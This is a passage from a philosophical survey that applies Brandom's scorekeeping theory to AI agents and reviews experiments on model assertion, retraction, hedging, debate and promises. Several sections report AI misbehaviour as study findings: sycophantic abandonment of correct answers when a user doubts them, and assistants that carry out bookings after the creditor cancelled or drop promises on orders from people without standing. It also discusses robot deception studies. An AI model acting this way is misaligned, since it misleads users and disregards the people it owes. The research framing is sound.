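Laurier also objects to the rule that a speaker who makes two incompatible claims is entitled to neither. He thinks Brandom cannot have intended this, and proposes that a commitment should cancel entitlement to a rival claim only if the speaker is entitled to the commitment itself. Suppose an agent says a report went out on Monday, and has a receipt to support this, but later carelessly writes that it went out on Tuesday. Under the original rule, the agent loses its entitlement to both claims. Under Laurier's version, it stays entitled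 to the Monday claim, which seems fairer to speakers who sometimes make mistakes.

Laurier's positive proposal would change the debate about AI more deeply. He suggests starting from acknowledgements of commitments and using norms of rationality to explain what follows from what. For example, it would be irrational to acknowledge that the sky is red and refuse to acknowledge that it is not blue. He regards acknowledging as an intentional act that statuses cannot explain. If he is right, other people's attitudes could never be enough to bring an agent into the practice, because the agent would have to acknowledge something itself. The old dispute about whether models have intentions would then arise again at the start of the theory.

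### Guesses, opinions and apologies

Labinaz (2018), in *Brandom's deontic scorekeeping model and the assertive family*, objects that the model doesn't distinguish kinds and degrees of assertion. Someone who says "The red pen is on the table" invites the question "How do you know?" and allows others to repeat the claim. If the speaker says that the pen is *probably* on the table, hearers can fairly ask "What makes you think so?", and they must keep the "probably" when they repeat the claim. Guesses, suppositions and declarations of certainty differ in other ways. Labinaz argues that in Brandom's model a speaker is either fully committed to a claim or not committed to it.

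Defenders can answer that the difference lies in what the speaker has to justify. Someone who says that the pen might be on the table only has to show that this is possible. Labinaz makes three objections to this reply. First, the reply does not cover guesses and suppositions, which are not assertions of any kind. Second, Brandom treats hedged remarks as ways of holding back from a commitment, so it is unclear what commitment the speaker would be justifying. Third, nobody has said what follows from such a commitment.

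The last objection seems the easiest to meet. A speaker who says the pen is probably on the table can't also say it is probably in the car, so "probably" claims do have consequences that a scorekeeper could record. The point about guesses is stronger, and Brandom would need a score with more kinds of entry to deal with it. Labinaz prefers an approach based on the philosopher J. L. Austin, in which each kind of speech act has its own socially accepted procedure. These procedures can differ in how much evidence the speaker needs, how firmly the act commits the speaker, and how far it expresses the speaker's own belief.

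Chatbots often hedge, so people who keep score on them need these distinctions. If an agent says "the report probably went out on Monday" and a manager later accuses it of a false statement, the manager has misjudged the kind of act, whatever the agent's status. An attribution may also be right for one kind of speech act and wrong for another. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that even a chatbot capable of assertion might lack the agency and social standing needed to apologise, and that it is hard to see how a chatbot could have genuinely first-person beliefs. Someone could therefore accept an agent's correction about the report and still regard the "I'm sorry" before it as empty.

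### Leighton's choice of framework

Leighton argues that people disagree about whether models speak because they hold different theories of meaning. One theory requires speakers to intend that hearers recognise what they are trying to get across. Others require causal links between words and things, or a biological function of tracking the environment. Pragmatists look to the role that words play in reasoning and social life. Leighton proposes starting from the observation, which all sides can accept, that models take up what people say, repair misunderstandings and respond to correction. If a user asks what Paris is known for and then explains that she meant Paris, Texas, the model changes its answer. Leighton would add further requirements only when some purpose calls for them.

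Leighton agrees that treating a sentence as being about the world is not enough to make it so. People must also be *entitled* to treat it that way, which requires that others can challenge it, that users give it up when it proves wrong, and that observations or instrument readings can count against it. An agent's statement about the report easily meets these conditions in an office where people check receipts. But so does an entry in the server log, which commits nobody until somebody relies on it. The conditions help show that the agent's words can be true or false, but they don't settle who must answer for them.

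Leighton distinguishes sensitivity to norms from responsibility under them. Models adjust to norms, but he thinks they do not recognise themselves as bound by any. He calls their outputs "commitment-apt", meaning that they can function as commitments in a conversation, but he assigns the commitments themselves to developers, deployers and users. Part of his evidence is that models do not carry corrections into new conversations. He thinks memory alone would not make a model responsible, because a responsible agent must also treat its earlier statements as its own and defend, revise or retract them when they conflict.

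Leighton's approach establishes that people can agree about what models do in conversation, and rely on it, without first agreeing on a theory of meaning. His verdict on responsibility is less neutral. He criticises others for turning the demands of one theory into entry conditions, but his own requirement of self-awareness is also a substantial demand. Brandom's speakers are often bound by consequences they have not noticed. Leighton can say that they are at least aware of being bound by something, but someone who defines acknowledgement by its role in conversation would dispute this.

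### What people attribute to machines

Experiments can test the premise that people attribute commitments to AI systems. In the most direct one, *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) recruited 399 people in the United States and analysed the answers of 333. Each read a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist, who was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, so he tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. This is false in half of the stories, but in the rest it happens to be true because she has just gone out.

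| Ken's statement | Said that the human lied | Said that the robot lied |
|---|---|---|
| False | 92% | 92% |
| True by accident | 75% | 64% |

The difference in the second row was not statistically significant. Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the human, and roughly three-quarters or more in every group said Ken had intended to deceive the guest. But when the statement was accidentally true, they attributed this intention to the human significantly more often than to the robot.

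People who accuse Ken of lying and blame him for it are holding him to his words, which comes close to attributing a commitment to him. But participants read in the story what Ken thought, even when Ken was a robot. The experiment therefore shows how people judge a robot once they accept that it has thoughts, and is weaker evidence of whether they would credit a real chatbot with any. Kneer also asked about lying, not promising, and the study predates today's chatbots.

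According to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, 498 participants in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* each read about a robot that lied, concealed an ability or state it had, or suggested one it lacked. They rated concealment as the most deceptive and approved of it least. People can call a robot's behaviour deceptive without thinking that the robot is answerable for it, because its designers may be the ones who deceived.

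When researchers ask about responsibility more openly, people disagree. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how people react to chatbots' apologies for mistakes, participants on average attributed moderate agency to chatbots, but about 31% placed control with the humans behind the AI. Studies comparing the norms of assertion for chatbots and people are still under way, according to HERA's *NIHAI*, a page about a European research project that Kneer leads. For now, the second premise of the short argument has some support, mostly from stories about robots.

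Kneer remarks that ordinary ideas about minds, rather than technical accounts, determine how we treat robots. That is probably true, but it does not make the treatment correct. He also warns that people who blame the robot may put too little blame on the humans who use it to deceive. That would be a harmful mistake if those humans are the ones responsible.

### Telling a mistaken attribution from a correct one

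Philosophers have proposed several tests of whether an attribution is correct. Fenoglio asks whether the speaker occupies the right position in a practice, and *AI assertion* requires that the outputs have the function of describing things and that others can sanction the speaker. Any such test must allow that most people could be wrong. It must also apply to Ann, or it will only restate the difference between people and machines.

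People can withdraw an attribution of commitment when they learn how a statement was produced. Ann's colleagues stopped treating her as committed when they learned that she had been reading an email aloud. Likewise, a manager might stop holding an agent to "the report went out on Monday" after learning that the sentence was part of a template the program prints every week. If no such discovery would change the manager's mind, the attribution is more like a habit than a judgement about the agent.

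Another question is whether the agent's commitment adds anything to the firm's. Suppose Ann knowingly gives a client false information and then leaves the firm. The firm still has to put things right, but the client also still has a complaint against Ann. Now suppose the firm replaces the model behind its agent after a similar false statement. If the client has a complaint only against the firm, the old model's supposed commitment added nothing to the firm's, and people who attributed one to the model were probably mistaken. A defender of the model can reply that the client has overlooked a complaint against it, as the manager overlooked the trainee's promise, but must then explain what the old model still owes and what would count as making amends.

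## Whether models track what has been asserted and on what grounds

Whoever answers for an AI agent's words, a manager who relies on its account of a meeting needs it to have kept track of what people said. That takes at least four abilities:

1. recognising what an assertion commits its speaker to
2. updating the record when a speaker takes something back
3. matching the strength of a claim to the grounds for it
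4. responding properly when somebody challenges a claim

A model could be good at one of these and poor at another. Researchers have mostly tested them separately and on different models, so the results can't be combined into one overall score.

### Asserting a sentence and reading it aloud

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is an absurd thing to say, although it could easily be true, since it can rain without the speaker knowing. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore, who discussed such sentences in 1942. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, and here the speaker then denies that belief. In scorekeeping terms, the speaker undertakes a commitment and refuses to acknowledge it in the same sentence. A model that only checked whether both halves could be true together would miss the problem, so the paradox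 is a good test of the first ability.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave this test to twelve models. Eleven were open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the twelfth was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers gave each of 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", three endings. Adding "but I don't believe that" produces a Moorean sentence, "but that's okay" a coherent one, and "but it isn't" a contradiction. The models had to judge whether each sentence made sense when someone said it sincerely. Overall, they accepted coherent sentences most often, Moorean sentences less often and contradictions least often, which is also how people rank them. The one exception was Haiku when it reasoned in writing before answering.

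The models might have memorised that sentences of this form are bad. To check, Zheng and colleagues first changed the wording, for example by putting a remark about another gate between the two halves. No model family accepted the reworded sentences more often than the originals. The researchers then kept the sentence but changed the situation. A teacher asks each pupil to read out a line from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads out the line and comments on it, saying, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This makes sense because Robin has only read out the first half.

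The models' answers reflected the difference. Acceptance of the Moorean sentence rose by 53 percentage points when they reasoned first and by 40 points when they did not. The coherent sentences gained only 6 and 15 points, which suggests that the classroom did not simply make every sentence seem more acceptable. Acceptance of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which is not on the worksheet, fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without, which suggests that the classroom did not excuse every Moorean sentence either.

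Ben needed the same ability when he overheard Ann reading an old email aloud and wrongly thought she was making a claim. Most of these models can tell reading aloud from making a claim, at least in a story where it is explicit that somebody is reading.

### The same model as speaker and as listener

A model could reach these verdicts by working out what someone in Robin's position would say, or by recalling what philosophers have written about Moore. To find out which, Zheng and colleagues used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical theory of how speakers and listeners reason about each other. It starts with a literal listener, who hears an utterance *u* and considers every situation *s* in which *u* is true:

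*L*₀(*s* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*s*) × *T*(*u*, *s*)

Here *P*(*s*) is how likely the situation was beforehand, *T* is 1 if *u* is true in *s* and 0 if it is not, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The speaker chooses among the things she may say in her situation. She prefers utterances that are true in few situations, because they tell the listener more. If all the situations were equally likely beforehand, this gives

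*S*₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ *A*(*s*, *u*) ÷ (the number of situations in which *u* is true)

where *A* is 1 if the norms for what she is doing allow the utterance and 0 if they do not. Finally, a more sophisticated listener works backwards from what such a speaker would say:

*L*₁(*s* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*s*) × *S*₁(*u* | *s*)

Four situations show why the norms matter.

| Situation | The gate | Robin's evidence | Robin's belief | What Robin is doing | Can she sensibly say the Moorean sentence? |
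|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closed | That it is closed | That it is closed | Asserting | No |
| 2 | Closed | None | None | Asserting | No |
| 3 | Closed | That it is closed | That it is open | Asserting | Yes |
| 4 | Open | That it is open | That it is open | Reading "closed" aloud | Yes |

The Moorean sentence is literally true in situations 2 and 3, so the literal listener gets situations 2 and 4 wrong. Two norms correct this. People reading aloud need only say what is printed, so Robin can say the sentence in situation 4. People asserting something need evidence for it, so she can't say it in situation 2. In situation 4 she can say either that the gate is closed or the whole Moorean sentence. The first is true in three situations and the second in two, so their weights are 1/3 and 1/2, and she chooses the Moorean sentence 60% of the time. A listener who reasons about this speaker infers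 that the situation is 3 or 4, which matches the table.

An example makes situation 3 seem less strange. A visitor to a glass skywalk may have read the inspection results and crossed safely several times, yet still step back because she expects the glass to give way. She could sensibly say, "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is." Her statement is permissible under the norm that people should assert only what their evidence justifies, but not under the rival norm that they should assert only what they believe.

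Zheng and colleagues then asked each model two kinds of question about twelve situations: how likely Robin was to say each of several sentences in a given situation, and how likely she was to have been in each situation given what she had said. A model that derives its second answers from its first should consider only the situations in which it predicts Robin would use the sentence.

Most models did not do this. They judged that the frightened visitor would say the skywalk was unsafe, which fits the belief norm. But when they were told that Robin had uttered the Moorean sentence, they judged that she could well be in the frightened visitor's position. Without written reasoning, the models in each family allowed the sentence in 2% to 34% of the situations where they had ruled it out. With written reasoning, they allowed it in 27% to 58%. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in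 more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers.

That conclusion goes a little further than the comparison allows. The researchers turned each rating into "possible" or "not possible" before comparing them. But a listener who hears an odd remark has to explain it, and may reasonably think of a frightened visitor even if few frightened visitors talk that way. The mentions of Moore are also weak evidence because, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer.

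A scorekeeper needs to track what Robin has committed herself to, but it doesn't need to reconstruct her state of mind. The verdicts suggest that these models treat an assertion as binding the speaker in a way that reading aloud does not. The mismatch also matters because scorekeepers keep score on themselves too, so a model that judges other people's assertions by one norm and chooses its own by another would keep an inconsistent score. The experiment provides only indirect evidence of this, because every question was about Robin. It also tested one speaker and one sentence at a time, so it doesn't show whether a model would confuse Ben's score for Ann with Cara's score for her.

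### Cancelling a suggestion

Speakers often suggest more than they state, and linguists call such a suggestion an implicature. Suppose Bo offers to help, and Aya says she thinks Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. She has suggested that Bo could buy them. If she adds that Cai must have found someone by now, she cancels the suggestion without retracting anything she stated. This is a smaller change than Ann's withdrawal of her claim about the report, but Bo still has to drop his conclusion.

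*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) uses 271 suggestions and cancellations from invented dialogues, newspaper articles and recorded telephone calls. Ninety people rated how likely the suggested claims were, with or without the cancelling remark, and the models had to say whether each claim was true. To succeed, they had to favour the claim after the first remark and become less confident in it after the second. In the invented dialogues, people succeeded in 90% of cases and the best model, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning switched on, in 76%. In the telephone calls, the figures were 72% and 40%.

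In the telephone conversations, the models had more trouble noticing what a speaker had suggested than lowering their confidence in it after a cancelling remark, and much of the gap between models and people was already there before the cancellation. Only one model spotted the original suggestion at a rate better than chance, with 60% compared with 78% for people. After a cancelling remark, the best model became less confident in 84% of cases, compared with 92% for people.

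Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also conclude that models are better at keeping beliefs than at changing them. In the telephone conversations, GPT-5.4 kept its view in 96% of cases after an irrelevant remark, but updated correctly in only 32% after a cancelling remark and 32% after one that should have strengthened the claim. But the comparison favours keeping a view, because a model only had to stay on the same side of the question to pass, even if it had missed the original suggestion. The researchers also estimated GPT-5.4's confidence from ten answers, so if all ten favoured the claim at the start, a strengthening remark could not raise the figure.

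### Old requests and current ones

When speakers change something they have stated outright, the model doesn't have to detect anything implied. Suppose a customer asks for a hotel in the north of a city and later says she would prefer the centre. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) investigated what happens to the first request inside eight language models from four families. The models read dialogues about bookings and similar tasks, taken from two collections, and then wrote database queries.

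The researchers trained simple classifiers to read information from the numbers a model computes as it processes the text. In 304 cases where a customer had changed a detail, the classifiers could still identify the old detail at its original mention 87% to 90% of the time, and the new detail at its own mention 89% to 94% of the time. This is partly because these networks are designed so that later words cannot change what has already been computed for earlier ones. Just before a model wrote its query, a classifier could identify fairly well which kinds of detail mattered, but did little better than chance at identifying which of two values was current.

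The models' own choices varied greatly with size. Dokme and Heck wrote pairs of dialogues that differed only in a final cue about which value applied, and counted a success only if the model chose correctly in both. Scores ranged from 2.7% for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to 72.1% for a Llama model with 70 billion.

A model may contain information without using it, so Dokme and Heck also hid particular mentions of values from the later stages of processing. Hiding the mention of a current value reduced the model's support for that value by an average of 14.66 units on a logarithmic scale, compared with 6.31 for a value the customer had replaced. So replacing a value weakened its influence on the models but did not remove it. Four turns after a change, four of the eight models depended more on the original mention of the old value than on the mention of the new one. The other four showed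 no clear difference.

People remember withdrawn claims too, and they should. If Cara forgot that Ann had said "Monday", she could not understand why Ben had told the client the same thing. A withdrawn claim causes trouble only if people keep acting on it. Contrary to the older complaint about memory, these models had a record of what the customer had said, but they often failed to apply it.

The models also made mistakes other than choosing the old value over the new one. One model left 687 required details out of its queries. Dokme and Heck found that it had favoured a wrong value in only 38 of these cases. In 230, it had not identified this kind of detail as relevant, and in 197 it seemed to have the information it needed but still left the detail out. The remaining cases were unclear. A separate program that selectively corrected the queries raised the share of exactly correct ones from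 31.8% to 62.1% across five models.

### Tracing one retraction

Replacing "north" with "centre" changes one entry. Withdrawing a premise is harder, because other claims may rest on it, and the commitment stores in Prakken's rules don't deal with those claims.

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu et al., 2026) proposes a remedy that divides the work between a language model and ordinary code. The model classifies each remark as one or more of eight operations, such as reporting an observation, proposing a hypothesis or revising a claim. The code then updates a map that records who made each claim, what it rests on and whether it still stands. To check a new statement, the code traces everything the statement rests on, directly or indirectly, and accepts it only if all of those grounds still stand. When somebody withdraws a claim, the code traces the claims that rest on it.

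In one example, a team has six weeks to build a feature that lets several users edit a document at the same time. Alice, who is in charge, chooses the software library Yjs, running through a central server. Bob objects on the record that Yjs will store more and more data if people edit a document for months. The map shows that Alice's decision rests on the proposed design and on three assumptions: that documents are short, that people edit them in bursts, and that nobody has confirmed a plan for long-running project documents.

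A week later, the company confirms the plan. The map handles the change in four steps:

1. The third assumption no longer stands.
2. The code looks for claims that rest on it and finds only Alice's decision.
3. The code looks for claims that rest on the decision and finds none, so it stops.
4. The program reports that the decision needs another look, but does not cancel it.

The team had also concluded that it could not write its own software in time, but nobody has to reopen that conclusion, because it depends on the six-week deadline. If Alice had instead withdrawn the assumption that documents are short, the search would have gone further, because Bob's remark that the design would probably be good enough for current use depends on that assumption. The design depends partly on his remark, and the decision depends on the design.

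This is close to what Brandom asks of a scorekeeper when a speaker withdraws a claim, but the map is cruder in that it treats a statement as grounded only if everything recorded in its support still stands. Suppose Ann supports her claim about the report with both a receipt and Dev's word. If Dev then takes back what he said, the map will flag Ann's claim. The flag is sensible as a warning, but Ann is still entitled to her claim because the receipt is enough to support it.

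The map helped the models a good deal. He and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 930 reasoning problems in which the premises change seven times. It answered correctly after all seven changes in 16.1% of the problems on its own and in 34.8% with the map. In long open-ended conversations, the benefit was small and appeared only for questions whose evidence had later been revised.

GPT-4o could follow the links between steps of an investigation once they had been set out. In 64 cases, the researchers asked it which steps a withdrawal would affect. It answered all 64 perfectly when it saw only the relevant chain of steps, and 61 when it had to find the chain in a much longer file. Working out the links from ordinary talk is harder. In a scripted conversation between three engineers, no model classified more than 63% of the remarks exactly right. At the four turns where the state of the discussion changed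 most, none got more than half exactly right. When the changes were explicit edits to a list of premises, however, GPT-4o caught 4,355 of the 4,361 removals that mattered. Newer models may well be better at interpreting conversation, but the contrast suggests that people who want an agent to drop a claim should say so plainly.

### Strong claims and weak grounds

A scorekeeper must also judge how strongly to put a claim. Others may reason from the claim without having seen the evidence, so an exaggeration can spread into their conclusions. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) uses this part of Brandom's theory to motivate a measure of exaggeration. The study compares 225 argumentative texts: 75 by human experts, 75 by other human writers and 75 by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

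Bakhshi distinguishes genuine marks of uncertainty, such as "may" or "some studies suggest", from performed hesitancy, which sounds cautious without limiting the claim, as in vague remarks about how complex an issue is. The models' texts had 0.114 marks of performed hesitancy per sentence, about twice as many as texts by either experts or non-experts. They had more genuine marks per sentence (0.242) than texts by non-experts (0.182) but fewer than texts by experts (0.283). The models had been instructed to engage honestly with uncertainty, which probably raised their figure.

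The main measure combines these counts with the number of rhetorical devices, such as lists of three parallel phrases:

divergence = (devices per sentence × performed hesitancy per sentence) ÷ (genuine uncertainty per sentence + 1)

On average, the models scored 0.017, the experts 0.009 and the non-experts 0.012. But because the formula uses multiplication, a text with no performed hesitancy scores zero, however extravagant its claims. One of Bakhshi's own examples of overclaiming begins "Without question" and calls the consequences of sleep loss "nothing short of profound". It seems to contain no performed hesitancy, so its divergence score would be zero.

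The study also used a language model to mark up the texts, without formally checking its markup against human readers, and did not examine whether the writers had evidence for what they said. It therefore shows that the models wrote in a different style, but not that they claimed more than they had grounds for. A more direct test would control what grounds the model has. For example, researchers could tell an agent only that Dev thinks he sent the report, then see whether it tells the manager that Dev thinks he sent it or that the report was sent.

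### Persuading an audience and winning under the rules

Readers may find a claim convincing even if its author could not defend it. Robinson and colleagues held 192 debates about the British government's role in healthcare, immigration and welfare to compare persuasiveness with formal success. The participants were thirteen students and nine artificial debaters built from GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Both sides were models in 144 debates, a student faced a model in 36, and both sides were students in 12. More than 3,000 people read pairs of excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker, while Prakken's rules determined who had formally won.

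Readers found all nine AI debaters more persuasive than any of the thirteen students. In the formal ranking, however, first place went to a student who had ranked fifteenth for persuasiveness, and four other students were in the top ten. The debater that readers found most persuasive, a version of GPT-4o with several cooperating components and a database of arguments, came thirteenth in the formal ranking.

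Robinson and colleagues see a gap between fluent rhetoric and strong argument. The first ranking does seem to be a poor guide to the second, but the formal results are not a very good measure of argument. A debate that reached the time or turn limit was a draw, so a debater who never conceded or retracted could not lose, however bad their arguments. A language model also classified the moves and tracked the commitments, and each artificial debater judged for itself whether it had lost. The models may have done worse partly because they were quicker to give in, which Robinson and colleagues mention as a possible bias. They did not test whether the differences between the rankings were larger than chance would produce. The three underlying models are also old, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would argue.

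### Backing down without a reason

A model that concedes too easily causes more trouble in an office than in a debate. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, and one form is abandoning a correct answer as soon as the user objects. Suppose an agent finds a receipt showing that a report went out on Monday and tells the manager so. When the manager asks, "Are you sure?", the agent apologises and says the report went out on Tuesday.

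On Brandom's account, the agent was still entitled to its claim by default, because the manager had not asserted anything incompatible with it. The agent should have mentioned the receipt. By backing down, it treated its entitlement as lasting only until somebody sounded doubtful. If Ben has already passed the claim on to the client, he also loses the support he was relying on, though nobody has found anything wrong with it.

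"I don't think that's right" is a slightly harder case, because the manager has made a claim that conflicts with the agent's. If both are entitled to their claims by default, neither claim automatically overrides the other. The agent should then produce the receipt and ask why the manager disagrees. It should withdraw its claim if the manager has a better reason, or if the agent never had good grounds for it. Even under Prakken's rules, where a bare "why?" calls for a reply, a speaker who has a good reason should normally give it rather than retract the claim.

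How often a model abandons correct answers is therefore an imperfect measure of this failure. A model that guessed correctly has little basis for its answer and may be right to back down. Another model might never abandon an answer because it ignores all objections, including Cara's evidence from the server log. To distinguish good scorekeeping from backing down too easily or ignoring objections, researchers need to vary what the model knows and what reason the challenger gives.

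Liu's exploratory experiment varied whether a model could check wrong answers it was given, and the model adopted them far less often when it could. But Liu supplied the wrong answer before the model had given its own, so the result concerns deference to someone else's claim more than withdrawal of the model's own. An agent that can find the record supporting its answer should also be better able to defend that answer.

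A challenge that comes with a reason calls for a different response from one that doesn't. *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* examines one exchange with Claude Sonnet from November 2025. Muhammad asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model answered that adults should generally be free to choose, that such companions can provide "genuine comfort", and that their risks call for regulation, not a ban. Muhammad then told it to suppose that long-term studies had found that companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. The model agreed that this would conflict with its earlier claims and make a ban easier to defend. But it kept saying what would follow *if* the data showed serious harm, and never said that its claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that the model described how its position would change but did not change it.

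This seems too harsh. The studies were stipulated, so a careful person might also have answered conditionally. It also isn't clear that the model had to give up its claim about comfort, because something can comfort people now and harm them over the years, as alcohol does. But Muhammad is right that the conditional answer leaves unclear what the model is still committed to. A user who needed to know could have asked whether it still maintained that AI companions provide genuine comfort, then checked whether its advice about a ban was consistent with the answer.

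## Whether models track promises and who may cancel them

Anyone with good grounds may challenge a claim, but only certain people may cancel a promise. If Ann has promised Ben a report by noon, Cara can't release her from the promise, even if Cara is senior to both of them. What Ann still owes doesn't depend on who spoke last or who ranks highest, so promises are a good test of whether a model keeps score or follows simpler cues like these.

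### The promise to book a room

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, simulated an office channel in which a whole team talks to one AI assistant. In one kind of episode, Alice asks the assistant to book a room called Maple for Friday once the agenda is final, and it replies that it will. The researchers wrote this reply so that every model starts with the same promise. Other colleagues then chat and ask the assistant small questions, such as what the IT helpdesk's number is. At some point Bob, another colleague, tells the assistant not to book Maple. Either one or twenty steps later, an automated message announces that the agenda is final, and the assistant has to decide what to do.

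Bob's message should not cancel the promise, because the assistant owes the booking to Alice. Like Singh, Wei and colleagues give the power of release to the creditor and to whoever the governing policy authorises. For a promise *c*, the people with standing to release are

{the creditor of *c*} ∪ {anyone the creditor named to decide on *c*} ∪ {anyone the operator's policy lets release *c*}

where the operator is the organisation that runs the assistant. Standing depends on the person and the particular promise. Bob can't cancel Alice's room, but he can cancel a report that the assistant promised to him.

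The researchers varied who spoke and what they said, which gave fifteen conditions.

| What happens after the promise | Conditions | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody cancels | 1 | Book the room when the agenda is final |
| Alice cancels, outright or with a hint | 2 | Don't book |
| A colleague whom Alice put in charge cancels, outright or with a hint | 2 | Don't book, and tell Alice |
| Bob cancels, outright or with a hint | 2 | Book |
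| Alice's manager cancels, outright or with a hint | 2 | Book, if the policy gives managers no such power |
| An automated notice cancels | 1 | Book |
| Bob or the manager reports that Alice has cancelled | 2 | Ask Alice |
| Bob says, truly or falsely, that the room is unavailable | 2 | Check |
| Alice cancels, then Bob says to go ahead after all | 1 | Don't book |

An assistant that always obeyed the last speaker would cancel the booking when Bob asked. One that always obeyed the highest-ranking person would cancel it when Alice's manager asked, and would ignore the colleague Alice had put in charge.

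The test has 1,440 episodes, which combine the fifteen conditions with eight kinds of promise, three wordings, two delays and two sets of instructions. Under a short policy in one set of instructions, only the requester or someone they name may cancel a request, managers have no such authority by default, and the assistant should check any other cancellation with the requester. The other set did not cover cancellation. Wei and colleagues used two kinds of promise, including room bookings, to tune the test and took their results from the other six, such as ordering equipment and deploying software.

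### Obeying the wrong person and ignoring the right one

An assistant can make two opposite errors. Unauthorised release means dropping a promise on the word of someone without standing to cancel it, without checking with the creditor. Override means carrying out a promise after the creditor or her delegate has cancelled it. Testing for only one would be misleading, because an assistant could avoid unauthorised release by never dropping a promise, or avoid override by dropping every promise. The table gives the rates of both errors for six models without the policy. The last column shows how often each model failed to carry out a promise that nobody had cancelled.

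| Model | Override | Unauthorised release | Dropped though nobody cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 18% | 8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 19% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 61% | 64% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21% | 58% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 64% | 31% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0% | 28% | 17% |

The last column matters because a model that forgets a promise looks as if it had obeyed Bob. Llama dropped promises just as often when nobody had said anything about them, so it was mostly forgetting. The 17% for gpt-6.1-sol arose because one kind of promise was to post an announcement, but the request left out the text. The model sensibly asked for it, and the scripted creditor never supplied it.

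Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma mostly overrode cancellations. In the transcripts, Qwen3.5-9B accepts Alice's cancellation politely and then books Maple a few turns later, when the agenda is final. Dokme and Heck found something similar when customers changed a request. Their models had the new information but often failed to apply it. Even a reminder didn't always help. When the policy led Gemma to ask the creditor whether she had really cancelled, Gemma sometimes carried out the promise even after she confirmed that she had.

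The two models with the fewest overrides were too ready to obey. When a colleague with no say in the matter declared the promise cancelled, Qwen3.8-27B dropped it in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%. When the creditor's manager did so, they dropped it in 97% and 100% of runs, respectively. The average for gpt-6.1-sol is lower because it was more careful with less direct messages, checking with the creditor after 92% of colleagues' hints and 97% of automated notices. But it also deferred to rank in doubtful cases. It checked in 89% of runs when a colleague reported that the creditor had cancelled, but never when the creditor's manager reported the same thing.

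The models did respond to standing. Across all six, standing made the odds that a model would drop the promise nearly six times as high, while outranking the creditor made them about 1.6 times as high. The models did much worse when Alice cancelled and Bob then said to go ahead after all. Every model except gpt-6.1-sol acted on Bob's word in at least 67% of runs, and Gemma did so every time. Qwen3.5-9B usually acted without waiting for the condition the creditor had originally set.

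Wei and colleagues counted an unauthorised release only if the model dropped the promise without asking the creditor, and a short message to Alice would have settled the matter. One could still object that heeding Bob isn't always a mistake, since in many offices a colleague who says "don't bother with the room" knows that the meeting is off, and an assistant that books it anyway will seem obtuse. This objection has more force for managers, whose authority varies between firms, so the researchers didn't score cancellations by managers when the instructions contained no policy.

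### Which information corrects which mistake

Adding the policy cut unauthorised release from 28% to 1% in gpt-6.1-sol and from 64% to 21% in Qwen3.8-27B. It did little to reduce override. Qwen3.5-9B still carried out 62% of cancelled promises and Gemma 43%, and gpt-6-luna's rate rose from 21% to 49%.

A model might err because it doesn't know the rule, has lost track of whom it made the promise to, or has lost track of whether the promise still stands. To distinguish these causes, Wei and colleagues removed the policy and supplied the missing information separately. One version added a sentence stating that a promise belongs to the person who received it and that only they, or someone they name, can release it. At every turn, another version showed the model a line naming the open promise, its creditor and any delegate. A further version added the promise's current status to that line, including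 any valid release. The researchers, not the model, kept this record, and it was always accurate. Each cell in the table gives the override rate, then the rate of unauthorised release.

| Model | Nothing added | Principle | Creditor named | Creditor and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% / 18% | 72% / 15% | 63% / 19% | 24% / 19% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% / 19% | 46% / 13% | 74% / 3% | 32% / 3% |
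| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% / 61% | 31% / 54% | 47% / 49% | 58% / 43% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21% / 58% | 33% / 55% | 37% / 19% | 3% / 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% / 64% | 6% / 37% | 9% / 10% | 0% / 10% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0% / 28% | 3% / 7% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The principle helped the two models that most readily obeyed outright cancellations. Naming the creditor reduced unauthorised release in almost every model, but it made Gemma, Llama and gpt-6-luna override more often. The line still showed the assistant as owing Alice an open commitment after she had cancelled it, and the models acted on it. Adding the commitment's status cut override by more than half in every model that still overrode often, except Llama.

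A designer who records only who owes what to whom may therefore make an agent worse at respecting cancellations. The nine-status record of Nguyen and colleagues avoids this problem because it tracks each commitment until it ends.

### A ledger that the agent keeps

Outside an experiment, nobody gives an agent a perfect record. Wei and colleagues therefore gave five of the models a ledger and two tools, one for adding promises and one for marking them as open, released, done or on hold. They told each model to record every promise and every change, but didn't specify who may release a promise. They showed the model its own ledger after each message.

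Override almost disappeared in four of the five models. It fell from 67% to 6% in Qwen3.5-9B, from 53% to 4% in Gemma and from 21% to zero in gpt-6-luna. These models could already recognise Alice's cancellation when she made it, but they needed somewhere to record it until it became relevant.

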